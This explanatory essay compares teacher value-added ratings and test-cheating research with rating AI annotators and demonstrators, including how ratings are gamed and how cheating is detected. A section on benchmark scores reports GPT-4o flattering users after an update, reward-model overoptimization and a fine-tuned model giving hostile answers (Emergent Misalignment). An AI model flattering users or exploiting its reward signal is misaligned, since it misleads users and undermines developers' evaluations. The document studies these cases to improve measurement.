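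The developer could instead flip a coin for each person before every run, so that each model learns from a random half of the team. A regression of the success rates on who took part then estimates each person's average contribution. If the contributions roughly add up, the standard error is about 0.7 points, because every run provides evidence about all 20 people. In the cup example, this method would give Ana, Ben and Cara 20 points each, since Ben would be absent from half of the runs that included Ana. However, it measures what people contribute to a smaller team, and their work may add less when everyone's data is included.

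The developer then needs to check the ratings on new work. The demonstrators could record another set of randomly assigned scenes, and the developer could train several models without the lowest-rated people's demonstrations and several without those of an equal number of people chosen at random. Comparing the predicted performance gap between the two groups of models with the actual gap would give the forecast bias, as in the school experiments. The new tests should cover the conditions in which the robot will work, including some that the demonstrators never saw.

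It also matters whether the rating is a total or an average. If Ana records 100 demonstrations that contribute 0.05 points each and Ben records 20 that contribute 0.15 each, Ana has contributed 5 points and Ben 3. The total measures the value of their past work, but the average is a better guide to whom to ask for the next demonstration, unless Ben's is higher only because he recorded fewer and so repeated himself less.

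Using small policies could make all this training affordable, since the data selected by applying CUPID to them also helped a larger model. But that result concerns whole datasets, so before using ratings from a small policy to decide anyone's pay, a developer would have to show that ratings from the larger model put the same people in roughly the same order.

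## Follow-up studies: short-term scores and later results

Developers can rate a demonstrator by how well a robot performs soon after training, just as schools rate a teacher by students' scores on a spring test. But schools want students to keep what they learn, and developers want systems that still work months later. Several researchers have followed students for longer to see whether the teachers with the best short-term scores also had the best later results.

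### Calculus at the Air Force Academy

*Does Professor Quality Matter* (Carrell and West, 2010) studied 10,534 students at the US Air Force Academy between 2000 and 2007. Students take about 30 required courses. The registrar spreads women and recruited athletes evenly across sections of about 20, then assigns the other students at random, so students can't choose their professors.

Everyone teaching a course uses the same syllabus and gives the same exams. In calculus, one professor marks the first question for all students, another marks the second, and so on. A lenient marker therefore can't raise only their own students' results. Introductory calculus leads to nine other maths, physics and engineering courses that even humanities students have to take.

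A calculus professor one standard deviation above average raised students' calculus results by about 0.05 standard deviations. The calculus professors also affected results in the later courses, and by about as much. To see whether the same professors did well on both, Carrell and West split a professor's later effect into two parts:

$$L_j = \rho F_j + \phi_j$$

Here $F_j$ is professor $j$'s effect on calculus results, $L_j$ is the effect on results in later courses, $\rho$ is the share of $F_j$ that carries over to those courses, and $\phi_j$ is what the professor contributed that the calculus exam did not measure. The estimate of $\rho$ was −0.14, but it would be well above zero if calculus results were a good guide to later ones.

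Carrell and West ranked the professors by their effect on calculus results and by their effect on results in later courses. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.68. The professor ranked last for later courses was seventh for calculus results and sixth in students' evaluations. Carrell and West conclude that professors who excel at raising calculus results harm their students' later performance.

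The evidence for harm is weaker than this suggests. The negative relation between the two effects was not statistically significant, and its confidence interval includes every possible correlation, from −1 to 1. The model's estimate of the correlation between the true effects is only about −0.15.

Shrinkage probably explains much of the gap between −0.15 and −0.68. In the data, a section that did unusually well in calculus for reasons unrelated to its professor tended to do equally well in later courses. Shrinkage therefore reduces a professor's estimates heavily when students did well in both calculus and later courses, because a strong section could explain both results. It reduces them much less when students did well in one and badly in the other, which pushes the professor's two estimates apart. A rough calculation from the published variances, assuming seven sections of 20 students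 per professor, gives a correlation of about −0.4 between the estimates even if the true effects are unrelated. If the true correlation is −0.15, the estimates would correlate at about −0.6.

The study therefore gives no sign that raising calculus results also raised later ones, but it doesn't establish that raising calculus results harmed later ones. Its finding that professors with more than three years' experience did worse on calculus results and better on later ones relies on the same estimates, so the same caution applies.

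Carrell and West could rule out several other explanations. Random assignment makes sorting unlikely. Professors of the later courses had no "effect" on earlier calculus results, so the data pass the kind of placebo test that data from North Carolina's schools failed. Professors' traits also didn't predict which students dropped out.

If the negative relation is real, it could have several causes. All the professors saw the exam in advance, so some may have taught to it while more experienced colleagues covered the subject more broadly. Students who found calculus easy may have worked less afterwards. Students with a disappointing grade may have worked harder, in which case a weak professor would get credit for the students' effort. The data can't separate these explanations, and the last one shows that a later outcome isn't automatically a fairer measure of teaching.

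Random assignment makes the professors' classes comparable, so the estimate of $F_j$ is fair, but it can't fix a badly chosen outcome. If a professor adds four points to exam scores by drilling old exam questions, that professor's estimate will correctly include those four points. Adding more students makes the estimate more precise, but estimating $\phi_j$ requires also measuring what happens later.

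### Fading effects and different tests

Teachers' effects on test scores fade quickly. Carrell and West cite one study in which about 20 percent of the effect lasted into the next year. They also cite Kane and Staiger's experiment in Los Angeles, where about half of the effect on maths scores remained after one year and none after two.

Teachers' rankings wouldn't change if every teacher's effect faded by the same proportion. If one teacher adds 6 points and another adds 2, and half of each effect disappears, the first is still ahead by 3 points to 1. But Rothstein's 2008 study of North Carolina found a correlation of only 0.3 to 0.5 between a teacher's immediate effect and their effect over two years, so the immediate effect accounted for 9 to 25 percent of the variation in two-year effects.

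A different test can also change the result within the same year. The Measures of Effective Teaching project gave students state tests and supplementary tests in maths, which tested understanding of concepts, and English, which required short written answers. Kane and colleagues found that for each one-unit increase in a teacher's predicted effect, state scores rose by 0.96 units and supplementary scores by 0.66.

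The prediction was for state tests, and Kane and colleagues say there was no reason to expect a coefficient of 1 on anything else, so the 0.66 doesn't mean that the ratings were biased by a third. The two coefficients also have standard errors of 0.12 and 0.15, so chance could explain much of the gap. The project lost 40 percent of students from the supplementary tests, compared with 13 percent from the state tests.

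Higher-rated teachers raised scores on the supplementary tests on average, but Kane and colleagues report that the ratings correlated only about half as strongly with teachers' lasting effects on those tests as with their lasting effects on state tests. Using the same random assignment, Kraft (2019) found in *Teacher Effects on Complex Cognitive Skills and Social-Emotional Competencies* that teachers' effects on open-ended tasks varied a good deal but were only weakly related to their value added on state tests.

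### College and earnings

The best evidence that test-based ratings predict lasting outcomes comes from Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II*. They linked New York City school records to federal tax records to follow about a million children into early adulthood. They compared students whose teachers in grades four to eight had different value-added scores, adjusting for the students' earlier scores and other traits.

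Having a teacher one standard deviation better for one year raised the chance of attending college at age 20 by 0.82 percentage points, from an average of 37 percent, and raised earnings at age 28 by 1.3 percent. If the earnings gain lasted for a whole career, it would be worth about $39,000 per student, or $7,000 in present value at age 12. Students of higher-rated teachers were also less likely to have children as teenagers.

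The effects on test scores faded in New York too, but the effects on earnings were about as large as you would expect from the original test gains. Teachers who raise scores may also teach habits or skills that later tests don't measure.

This comparison assumes that, after adjustment for the recorded traits, nothing else that affects adult life differs between the students of higher- and lower-rated teachers. Chetty and colleagues call this "a very strong assumption". They therefore also used the staff-change design, which gave almost the same result for college attendance, 0.86 percentage points, but was too imprecise to be useful for earnings.

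Rothstein objected that adjusting for test scores may work when the outcome is next year's test but not when it is college attendance. Two children with the same score can have very different chances of going to college if one has richer parents. In North Carolina, higher-rated teachers tended to have fewer poor students. Rothstein repeated the first analysis there with outcomes from high school records, then also controlled for the average traits of each teacher's classes. The figures below are percentage-point gains from having a teacher who is one standard deviation better.

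| Outcome | Original method | With class and teacher averages |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated from high school | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Planned to attend college | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Planned to attend a four-year college | 1.35 | 0.73 |

All three gains fell by a third to a half. When Rothstein also added controls to the staff-change analysis, none of the long-run estimates differed significantly from zero. He concluded that value-added scores might be "completely uninformative" about teachers' long-run effects.

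Chetty and colleagues replied that the extra controls over-correct if better teachers tend to get richer students. They also argued that the staff-change estimates from North Carolina were too imprecise to rule out either no effect or an effect larger than New York's.

The second point is convincing, because failing to detect an effect in imprecise data isn't evidence that there is none. The first point shows only that Rothstein's lower figures could be too low, just as sorting could make the original figures too high. Even the lower figures in the table are well above zero, so some benefit for college attendance is likely, although its size is uncertain. The earnings result is less secure because it depends entirely on the strong assumption.

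Carrell and West's results are consistent with this, because a school test can predict college attendance even if one calculus exam at one university is a poor guide to later courses. Chetty and colleagues also measured only the part of teachers' long-run effects that goes along with higher test scores, so a teacher who helps students in other ways would get no credit for it.

### Teachers who improve behaviour

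In *The Full Measure of a Teacher*, Jackson (2019) looked for such teachers in data on about 574,000 ninth graders in North Carolina. He combined absences, suspensions, grades and promotion to tenth grade into a behaviour index, then calculated each teacher's value added to the index and to test scores.

A teacher one standard deviation above average in test-score value added raised on-time high school graduation by 0.12 percentage points. A teacher equally far above average in value added for behaviour raised it by 1.46 points, about twelve times as much. Jackson calculated each teacher's value added using data from other years, to keep the ratings separate from the results they were used to predict.

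In *What Do Test Scores Miss*, Jackson (2018) reports that the teachers who improved behaviour were often not the ones who raised test scores. Of the top third for behaviour, only 58 percent were above average for test scores, compared with nearly 40 percent of the bottom third. Jackson also reports that using both kinds of measure more than doubles the predictable variation in teachers' longer-run effects.

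Part of the advantage for behaviour is built in, because the index counts whether a student repeats ninth grade, and students who do are unlikely to graduate on time. But Jackson also found that behaviour value added better predicted whether students took the SAT, a college entrance test, and whether they planned to attend college, which are less directly tied to promotion to tenth grade.

More recent evidence suggests that neither measure is better for every purpose. Backes, Cowan and colleagues (2025), writing in the education magazine Kappan, compared the two measures for about 8,000 Massachusetts teachers and again found little relation between them. Teachers who raised test scores made their students more likely to attend a selective college, while those who improved attendance, grades and behaviour made their students more likely to attend college at all. The first effect was strongest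 for high-achieving students and the second for low-achieving ones.

### Benchmark scores and later model behaviour

For an AI developer, a score from a benchmark or a reward model is like the spring test. The later outcome is whether the system gives useful, accurate and safe answers once people rely on it. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have linked individual annotators or demonstrators to that outcome, so the available evidence concerns whole datasets and training methods.

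The gap between reward scores and real preferences is an old finding. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained small reward models to imitate a larger one, which stood in for human judgement. They then selected or trained chatbot answers to score well on the small models. The small models' scores kept rising, while the larger model's score rose at first and then fell. When they picked the best of several answers, the larger model's score roughly followed

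$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ measures how far the selected answers have moved from the chatbot's original ones, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the score peaks at 2.5 when $d$ is 5 and is back to zero when $d$ is 10. The same labels can therefore look helpful or harmful depending on how hard the developer pushes on the reward model, which the annotators don't control.

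A similar problem arose in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, after adding a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update did well in most of the company's tests and in a trial with a small group of users. After the full release, the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. The company had changed several things at once, but it later wrote that the new signal had probably weakened an older one that limited flattery.

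Demonstrations can also have effects that a narrow test misses. In their 2025 paper *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering coding requests with code containing undisclosed security flaws. On selected questions unrelated to coding, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original never did. A manager who checked only whether the code ran could have rated many of those demonstrations highly.

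For robots, the later outcome may be success under new conditions. In CUPID's recycling-bin task, the sliding demonstrations stopped working once the researchers moved the weight inside the bin. A second test with a rearranged bin would have revealed the problem before release.

### When models rate teaching

Developers increasingly use language models to judge people's work. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, tested whether such judgements predict results in teaching. They gave 16 language models transcripts of fourth- and fifth-grade maths lessons and asked them to rate seven aspects of the teaching. The transcripts came from a study of about 350 teachers in four US districts. Trained experts had already rated the lessons from video, and each teacher had a value-added score for that year.

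Hardy and Kim measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares lessons two at a time. A pair counts as +1 if the model and the other measure put the two lessons in the same order, and −1 if the orders are opposite. With no ties, τ is the average over all pairs, so agreement on six pairs out of ten gives 0.2.

The models' ratings agreed more with one another than with the experts' ratings. They were poorly related to students' learning gains, and for some aspects of teaching the relation was often negative. Models whose ratings were closer to the experts' were no better at matching learning gains. Some smaller or older models did slightly better on learning gains, apparently because their ratings depended on superficial features of the transcripts instead of following the instructions.

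Combining models often weakened the match between their ratings and learning gains. Hardy and Kim tried giving more weight to models that scored well on tests of teaching knowledge, and using only the lessons on which three models agreed. Neither method improved the match. The models made the same mistakes, so their agreement didn't show that their ratings were accurate.

Some of the weak relation must come from the data. The models read part of one lesson, while a value-added score covers a year and contains a lot of luck. That luck would normally pull the relation toward zero rather than make it negative. But all 16 models rated the same lessons, so if the better-sounding lessons in this sample happened to come from teachers with low scores, most of the models would show a negative relation. Their similar results are therefore much weaker evidence than 16 separate studies would be.

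The models included DeepSeek-R1 and others that newer systems have since overtaken, so the results may not hold for the best models of late 2026. Developers can still apply the study's method to those models. Before letting a model rate annotators or demonstrators, they can check whether its ratings both match an expert's opinion and predict the results of the annotators' or demonstrators' work.

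### Choosing a later outcome

A second outcome is most useful if the person being rated can't control how it is recorded. A teacher can improve this year's behaviour index by giving higher grades or reporting fewer incidents. Jackson therefore suggests measuring students' behaviour the following year, when other teachers record it. Similarly, a developer could wait some months and then have a separate team check how often a model trained on an annotator's labels gives wrong or unsafe answers.

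The developer should also decide in advance whose results to follow, and then follow all of them. Carrell and West could follow every student because the later courses were compulsory. If a developer checks only the answers that users complain about, it will miss confidently stated mistakes that nobody noticed.

Later outcomes also have more causes. Chetty and colleagues could not rate teachers directly by their students' earnings, because earnings depend on family advantages that the available controls didn't fully capture. A chatbot's results six months after training likewise depend on later training, new safety filters and who uses it. To isolate one group's contribution, the developer would have to keep a version of the model trained without that group's data and give both versions the same later tests.

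Waiting for a later outcome has a drawback even when that outcome is a better measure. Chetty and colleagues could not measure earnings at age 28 until about 15 years after the lessons, and by then many of the teachers would have left. The following example for annotators uses invented numbers.

A manager wants to give the hardest items to the better half of the team. If the manager knew everyone's true ability, the chosen half would average about 0.8 standard deviations above the team's mean. With an imperfect score, the gain is 0.8 times the score's correlation with true ability. An early score is ready after one month and has a correlation of 0.4. A follow-up score has a correlation of 0.8 but takes seven months. The table multiplies each score's gain by the number of months the manager can use that score.

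| Method | 12-month project | 24-month project |
|---|---|---|
| Early score only | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| Follow-up score only | 3.2 | 10.9 |
| Early score, then follow-up score | 5.1 | 12.8 |

On the shorter project, waiting for the better follow-up score is slightly worse than using the early one. On both projects, it is best to use the early score first and the follow-up score when it arrives, but only if the first decision is reversible. A manager who dismisses the lower-scoring half after a month can't bring back the good annotators among them when the follow-up results arrive.

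The manager can also use the follow-up results to improve the early score for the next project. For instance, if annotators who do well on golden questions about factual errors tend to produce better results later, but those who do well on questions about style don't, the factual questions should count for more. The manager can estimate these weights by following up only a random sample of the work. The Massachusetts results suggest that the weights will depend on which later outcome the manager chooses, so accuracy and safety may need separate scores.

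## Audits and behavioural studies: how people game a rating

A teacher who decides which absences to report, or an annotator who knows which items the manager will check, can get a better rating without doing better work. The American psychologist Donald Campbell described the general pattern, now called Campbell's law, in the 1970s. The more people rely on a number to make decisions, the greater the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it tracks.

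One of the four main ways to game a rating is to alter the results. A teacher may change students' wrong answers after a test, and an annotator may hand in a chatbot's answers as their own.

People can also narrow their work to what the rating covers. In Texarkana, a programme paid outside firms according to how much pupils' test scores rose, and the firms taught pupils the answers to questions on the final test. An annotator who is careful only with items that look like checks is doing much the same.

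Another way to game a rating is to choose whom or what it counts. Campbell described an employment office that rated staff by how many people they placed in jobs, which led them to concentrate on the easiest cases. The economists Jacob and Levitt studied cheating in Chicago's schools. Their 2003 paper, *Rotten Apples*, cites research that found schools placed more students in special education under test-based accountability. Baker and Xu had feared the same in Tennessee.

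Value-added ratings depend on gains, so unlike raw averages, they give people a reason to keep starting scores low. Campbell mentioned rumours that some programmes gave the first test in a way that kept scores down. An annotator whose bonus depends on improvement could make mistakes on purpose in the first week.

### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

Jacob and Levitt had every answer that Chicago students in grades three to seven gave on a multiple-choice test between 1993 and 2000, from more than 40,000 classes. They looked for two signs that should rarely appear together unless someone had tampered with the test.

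The first sign is a large gain that vanishes. If a teacher fills in correct answers, students' scores jump that year and fall back the next, because the students haven't learned anything extra. Jacob and Levitt measured this with

$$\text{SCORE} = g_t^2 + (1-g_{t+1})^2$$

where $g_t$ is the class's rank for gains this year, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and $g_{t+1}$ is the rank of the same students' gains the next year. A class that ranks at 0.95 and then at 0.10 scores 1.71. A good teacher's class might rank at 0.95 and then at 0.40, which gives 1.26.

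The second sign is an odd pattern of answers, which they measured in four ways:

- how unlikely it was that the most unusual block of identical answers in the class arose by chance
- how similar the students' answers were across the whole test
- whether that similarity was concentrated in a few questions
- whether students missed easy questions but got hard ones right, compared with others who had the same total score

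Either sign can have an innocent cause. A class may have been lucky on the first test, or its teacher may have spent months on fractions. Jacob and Levitt therefore estimated how much more often the two signs appeared together than they would without cheating. In most classes, the chance of an extreme rise and fall in scores increased only slightly as answers got odder, but it rose sharply among the classes with the oddest answers. They extended the trend from the ordinary classes to the oddest ones and treated the excess as cheating. For example, if the trend predicts that 60 of the 1,000 oddest classes will have an extreme rise and fall, but 260 do, then about 200 of them probably cheated, though the method doesn't show which ones.

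They estimated that cheating occurred in 3.4 to 5.6 percent of classes a year on at least one of four tests, depending on the cutoffs. They consider this a minimum because it leaves out teachers who gave students extra time and the common practice of filling in blank answers at the end of a test with the same letter.

Jacob and Levitt used simulations to test their method for detecting teachers who change students' answers. When they changed three consecutive answers to correct ones for a quarter of a class, the method detected it only 4 percent of the time. When they changed six answers for half the class, it did so slightly more than half the time. They also simulated a good teacher whose students made equally large gains through real learning, and the method wrongly flagged that teacher 2 percent of the time.

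Cheating also increased when more depended on the scores. From 1996, Chicago put schools with low reading scores on probation and made some students repeat a grade if they scored too low. In classes one standard deviation below average, each policy raised the rate of suspected cheating on a given test by roughly half a percentage point, compared with an overall rate of 1.1 percent. Classes with high-scoring students, which neither policy was likely to affect, showed no significant change.

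### The retests

In 2002 Arne Duncan, the head of Chicago's schools, invited the economists Jacob and Levitt to help choose classes for a second test. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) describes the results for 117 classes, 76 of which were under suspicion. Trained staff from the central office gave a different version of the test three to four weeks after the first and guarded the answer sheets closely. The table shows reading gains since spring 2001, except for the last row, which combines reading and maths. A typical student gains about 15 points a year.

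| Classes | Gain on first test | Gain on retest | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd answers, large gain | 28.8 | 12.6 | −16.2 |
| Odd answers, no unusually large gain | 16.6 | 7.8 | −8.8 |
| Ordinary answers, large gain | 20.6 | 21.1 | +0.5 |
| Chosen at random | 14.5 | 12.2 | −2.3 |

Reduced effort can't explain a loss of 16 points. The retest didn't count towards anything, so students might have tried less hard, but the randomly chosen classes lost only 2.3 points.

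Some of the fall could still be due to good luck that didn't repeat, because the most suspicious classes started with larger reading gains than the classes with ordinary answers. The maths comparison is fairer because the two groups started with almost equal gains, of 30.0 and 28.8 points. The suspicious classes then lost 10.7 points, while the others lost 3.3.

The method also missed some cases. Four classes did not look suspicious enough to be chosen by the method and were included only because officials had received anonymous tips about them. Those classes lost 6.8 points in reading. Chicago investigated 29 classes. The Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper, later reported that the district had fired six teachers and reprimanded three principals.

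### Atlanta

State investigators found cheating on a much larger scale in Atlanta. The official summary, *Deal releases findings of Atlanta school probe* (Office of Governor Nathan Deal, 2011), reports cheating on the 2009 state tests in 44 of the 56 schools examined. According to the summary, 178 teachers and principals cheated, and 82 of them confessed. Investigators conducted more than 2,100 interviews (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2011) and analysed erasures on answer sheets (Samuels, 2011, *Investigators Offer a Look Inside Atlanta’s Cheating Scandal*). Erasures fell in 2010, which the investigators took as further confirmation of cheating.

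The summary mainly blames pressure to meet targets, along with a culture of fear. It also says inflated scores kept thousands of children from getting remedial help. At 38 of the schools, principals were responsible for the cheating or directly involved in it, so a teacher's rating there could have been false even if the teacher had changed no answers.

### How cheating damages the next person's rating

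If a fourth-grade teacher inflates students' scores, the value-added model expects too much of their fifth-grade teacher.

In the Chicago retests, the most suspicious classes lost about 14 points more in reading than the randomly chosen classes, or almost a normal year's progress. A model that carries forward 0.7 of last year's score would predict scores about 10 points too high for these students the next year. A teacher whose whole class came from such a classroom would get a rating 10 points too low, and a teacher with a quarter of the class from there would get one about 2.5 points too low.

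A fifth-grade teacher who always takes over the same cheating colleague's students will be rated too low every year, because the students arrive with inflated scores. Luck on a test, by contrast, tends to even out over the years. The easiest way for the teacher to repair the rating is to cheat as well, which passes the inflated scores on to the sixth-grade teacher. It also hides the original cheating from Jacob and Levitt's method, which looks for gains that disappear the following year.

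Jacob and Levitt acknowledge that the 2001 scores in their study may have been inflated. They describe the teachers in the second row of the table as bad teachers who may have cheated to hide it. Some of those teachers may instead have inherited scores that were too high.

The same thing can happen when one annotator's labels become another's starting point. No one appears to have measured this, so the numbers in this example are invented. A reviewer corrects a first annotator's labels, and the manager rates the reviewer by the improvement. The first annotator has learned to recognise the golden questions and gets 95 percent of them right, but only 75 percent of the ordinary items. The reviewer raises accuracy on the ordinary items to 90 percent. A manager who uses 95 percent as the starting point will conclude that the reviewer made the labels 5 points worse, although accuracy on the ordinary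 items rose by 15 points.

Cheating can also distort estimates of difficulty. If several annotators copy leaked answers to a hard item, a statistical model will treat the item as easy, and an honest annotator who later gets it wrong will lose more credit than they should. To avoid both problems, the manager can have an expert judge the labels from before and after review on the same random sample of ordinary items.

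### Evading the checks

Most published evidence on gaming by annotators concerns undisclosed use of AI. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have counted how often annotators share golden questions, copy the majority or avoid hard items, but we can work out how much they would gain by doing so.

Annotators can easily find golden questions by comparing the items they remember. Suppose a project has 100,000 ordinary items, and each annotator gets a random 1,000 of them plus 50 golden questions from a pool of 100. Two annotators will have about 10 ordinary items and about 25 golden questions in common, so an item that both remember is probably a golden question. With a pool of 1,000 golden questions, they would share only two or three, and most of the items they had in common would be ordinary.

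Agreement scores reward people for guessing what others will say. If 70 percent of annotators prefer answer A, someone who prefers B and says so will match a random colleague 30 percent of the time, but would match 70 percent of the time by choosing A.

Skipping hard items can raise a rating just as much. An annotator who gets 95 percent of easy items right and 75 percent of hard ones averages 85 percent on an even mix. If they skip four out of five hard items, the average rises to almost 92 percent. A rating that adjusts for difficulty removes this advantage only if the manager can recognise the hard items as well as the annotator can.

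Annotators may also rush work that nobody checks, sometimes because the company pushes them to. In Fortune (2023), people who rated answers for Google's chatbot Bard said an automated system flagged them for taking too long, which Google disputed. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that a contractor who had worked for various AI companies admitted to either choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. A few golden questions would quickly expose someone who always picked the worst answer. Someone who chose at random would get about half of them right, and might never be caught if they could recognise the golden questions.

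### AI output passed off as human work

Annotators were submitting AI output well before 2025. Futurism, citing documents obtained by the magazine Inc., describes a project that the labelling company Scale AI ran for Google between March 2023 and April 2024. Contributors who were supposed to be experts submitted gibberish, false information and reasoning written by GPT models, and many of them still got paid.

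*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had paid online workers for written answers, 44 had noticed AI-written ones. The survey doesn't show what share of answers came from AI, because one suspicious answer was enough for a researcher to say yes, and others may have missed the AI text they received. Earlier studies it cites come closer to measuring how many workers use AI. A 2023 study estimated that 30 to 40 percent of workers used it to produce text, and in a 2025 study, 34 percent of participants on the Prolific website admitted using it for open-ended questions.

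The survey itself had this problem. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used AI to fill in parts of it, though the instructions did not forbid this.

Companies that train AI models also find their own contractors using AI. Cox spoke to three people working on OpenAI projects, one of whom said that using AI was the surest way to lose the job and that "tons" had been caught. Mercor, which employed two of them, says its contracts prohibit using language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used them. These accounts show that companies dismiss people for using AI, but not how many use it without getting caught.

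### Labels made with AI suggestions

AI can influence labels even when nobody breaks a rule, because many labelling tools show annotators a model's suggestion and ask them to review it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this effect with 410 annotators. The main task was to label 200 excerpts from New Yorkers' conversations about health and vaccination with themes from a list of 20. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some annotators worked unaided, while others saw themes suggested by GPT-4, either in a line of text or already highlighted on the form.

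Of the themes GPT-4 suggested, 40 percent were chosen by a majority of the unaided annotators. When annotators could see the suggestions, the figure was between 81 and 87 percent, depending on how the form presented them. Only 8 percent of the suggested themes were chosen by all five unaided annotators, compared with 38 percent when the form highlighted them.

Schroeder and colleagues then used the majority labels as the answer key for testing GPT-4. They scored it with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses themes or adds wrong ones. GPT-4's labels scored 0.47 against the unaided labels, and the same GPT-4 labels scored 0.79 against the labels that people had made with its suggestions. The score for Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way, with its labels also unchanged.

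The unaided labels weren't necessarily correct. Annotators often disagreed about these themes, and the suggestions may have helped some people notice things they would have missed. But the effect was large enough to change a researcher's conclusions. The theme of basing vaccine decisions on data appeared 4 times in the unaided labels and 19 times in the assisted ones. The test can't show which number is closer to the truth, and a developer with only the assisted labels wouldn't know the count was in doubt.

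The usual signs of carelessness were also missing. Annotators who saw suggestions worked no faster and failed no more comprehension checks, and they felt more confident. The checks used labels that nearly everyone in an earlier trial had agreed on, so they couldn't show whether people were relying on the AI for harder judgements.

An annotator who accepts every suggestion can therefore look excellent. Suppose each item has two possible labels and an AI model gets 80 of 100 right. Four annotators accept all its suggestions, while a fifth works alone and gets 90 percent right, whether or not the AI was correct. If the majority answer is the standard, the results are:

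| | True accuracy | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| The four who accept every suggestion | 80% | 100% |
| The one who works alone | 90% | 74% |

The careful annotator agrees with the majority on 72 of the 80 items that the AI got right, but on only 2 of the 20 it got wrong. Other checks may not correct this. The AI will probably answer easy golden questions correctly, and if it gives the same suggestion twice, the annotators who accept it will be perfectly self-consistent. The AI would also get a perfect score if it were tested against the majority answers.

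GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 are old models. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, so accepting its suggestions without checking them would do less harm per item. This behaviour would also be harder to detect, because a careful annotator would have fewer errors to correct.

### What the defences cost honest workers

Hiding the checks makes them harder to game. According to Cox, reviewers on the OpenAI projects must not tell contractors why they suspect AI use, because the explanation would help people hide it. But an honest contractor who isn't told the reason can't answer the accusation. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers, lists unclear evaluation metrics among the workers' problems.

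Changing the checks regularly is fairer because it doesn't depend on keeping the reasons secret. The company bears the main cost. In the example with two annotators comparing notes, expanding the pool from 100 golden questions to 1,000 means paying experts to answer ten times as many. Managers could also include questions that common AI models get wrong, to catch people who copy the AI. These questions are often hard for people too, so a wrong answer is weak evidence of cheating.

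Signs of AI use are unreliable as well. Velutharambath and colleagues found that the 44 researchers who had noticed AI-written answers most often cited an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work as clues. But some honest people write formulaically, and some work fast because they are good at the job. Yet 17 of the 44 rejected submissions and 17 blocked workers. Five used automated AI detectors, which OpenAI tells its contractors not to use when reviewing work because it considers them unreliable.

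Even a fairly accurate check can flag many honest people when cheating is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 annotators submit AI output, and a check catches half of them and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others. These rates are similar to those in Jacob and Levitt's simulations. The check will flag 25 cheats and 19 honest people. If the manager dismisses everyone flagged, more than two in five of those dismissed will be innocent.

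A retest can correct most of these mistakes. Suppose all 44 then label new items under supervision, and the retest catches 90 percent of the cheats and wrongly fails 5 percent of the honest people. The manager would dismiss 22 or 23 cheats and about one honest person. Chicago also waited for the retests before opening investigations. Retesting especially helps the best workers, because a check for unusually good results tends to flag them first. Jacob and Levitt think the false alarms in their 2002 selection were concentrated in classes with large real gains.

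Retests are expensive, and people resent them. Chicago could afford to retest no more than 120 classes, although Jacob and Levitt estimated that about 200 cheated each year. Some principals and parents refused to allow retests. Of the 117 classes retested, 41 were in comparison groups, which were needed to distinguish cheating from reduced effort. An annotation manager should likewise retest some people at random and pay everyone retested for their time. Supervised sessions may also take away the flexibility that, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, data workers value.

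Another way to detect copying is to look for agreement between annotators that an AI's answers can't explain. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) develops a method of this kind that needs no answer key. Suppose an AI labels 100 posts abusive, and two careful annotators each judge 20 of them harmless. They might pick 14 of the same posts, whereas random picks would overlap on about 4. Someone who copies the AI's labels and then changes 20 at random to hide it will share only about 4 of those changes with a careful annotator.

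Workers may use a different AI model from the one the manager checks against, so the study compares several models. The method also works poorly when careful people nearly always agree with the AI, because an honest annotator on an easy task could look just like someone who copied every answer.

Keeping the people being rated away from the scoring also helps. In Chicago, third-grade teachers could give the test to their own students, and suspected cheating on a given test was 0.67 percentage points more common in classes where the teacher did so. The Air Force Academy's shared marking of calculus exams prevented this. In annotation, the experts who write the answer key should work without seeing the annotators' labels or the AI's suggestions. This doesn't hurt honest annotators unless the company delays their pay until the results arrive in case others have cheated. The company can avoid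 that by paying for finished work on time and using the results only to decide who gets future work.

Companies could also allow AI use and ask annotators to report it. Nine of the 44 researchers had workers who volunteered that they had used an AI tool, which is clearer evidence of AI use than writing style. Annotators are unlikely to admit it if they would immediately lose the job. A company that wants an independent human opinion still has to forbid AI use. If it only wants correct labels, it can rate annotators by how often they correct the AI's mistakes and how often they change a correct suggestion to a wrong one.

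## Evaluations of rating systems in use

Washington, DC, attached unusually large rewards and penalties to its teachers' ratings. Its schools chancellor, Michelle Rhee, introduced a system called IMPACT in the 2009–10 school year. It gave every teacher a yearly score from 100 to 400, which could lead to dismissal or a permanent raise. Dee and Wyckoff (2013), in *Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance*, describe the rules for the first three years:

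| Score | Rating | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 350 or more | Highly effective | Bonus of up to $25,000, and a permanent raise after two such years in a row |
| 250–349 | Effective | None |
| 175–249 | Minimally effective | No normal yearly raise, and dismissal unless the next rating is higher |
| Below 175 | Ineffective | Immediate dismissal |

The permanent raise could reach $27,000 a year. For a new teacher in a high-poverty school, earning it would increase the present value of the next 15 years' pay by 29 percent.

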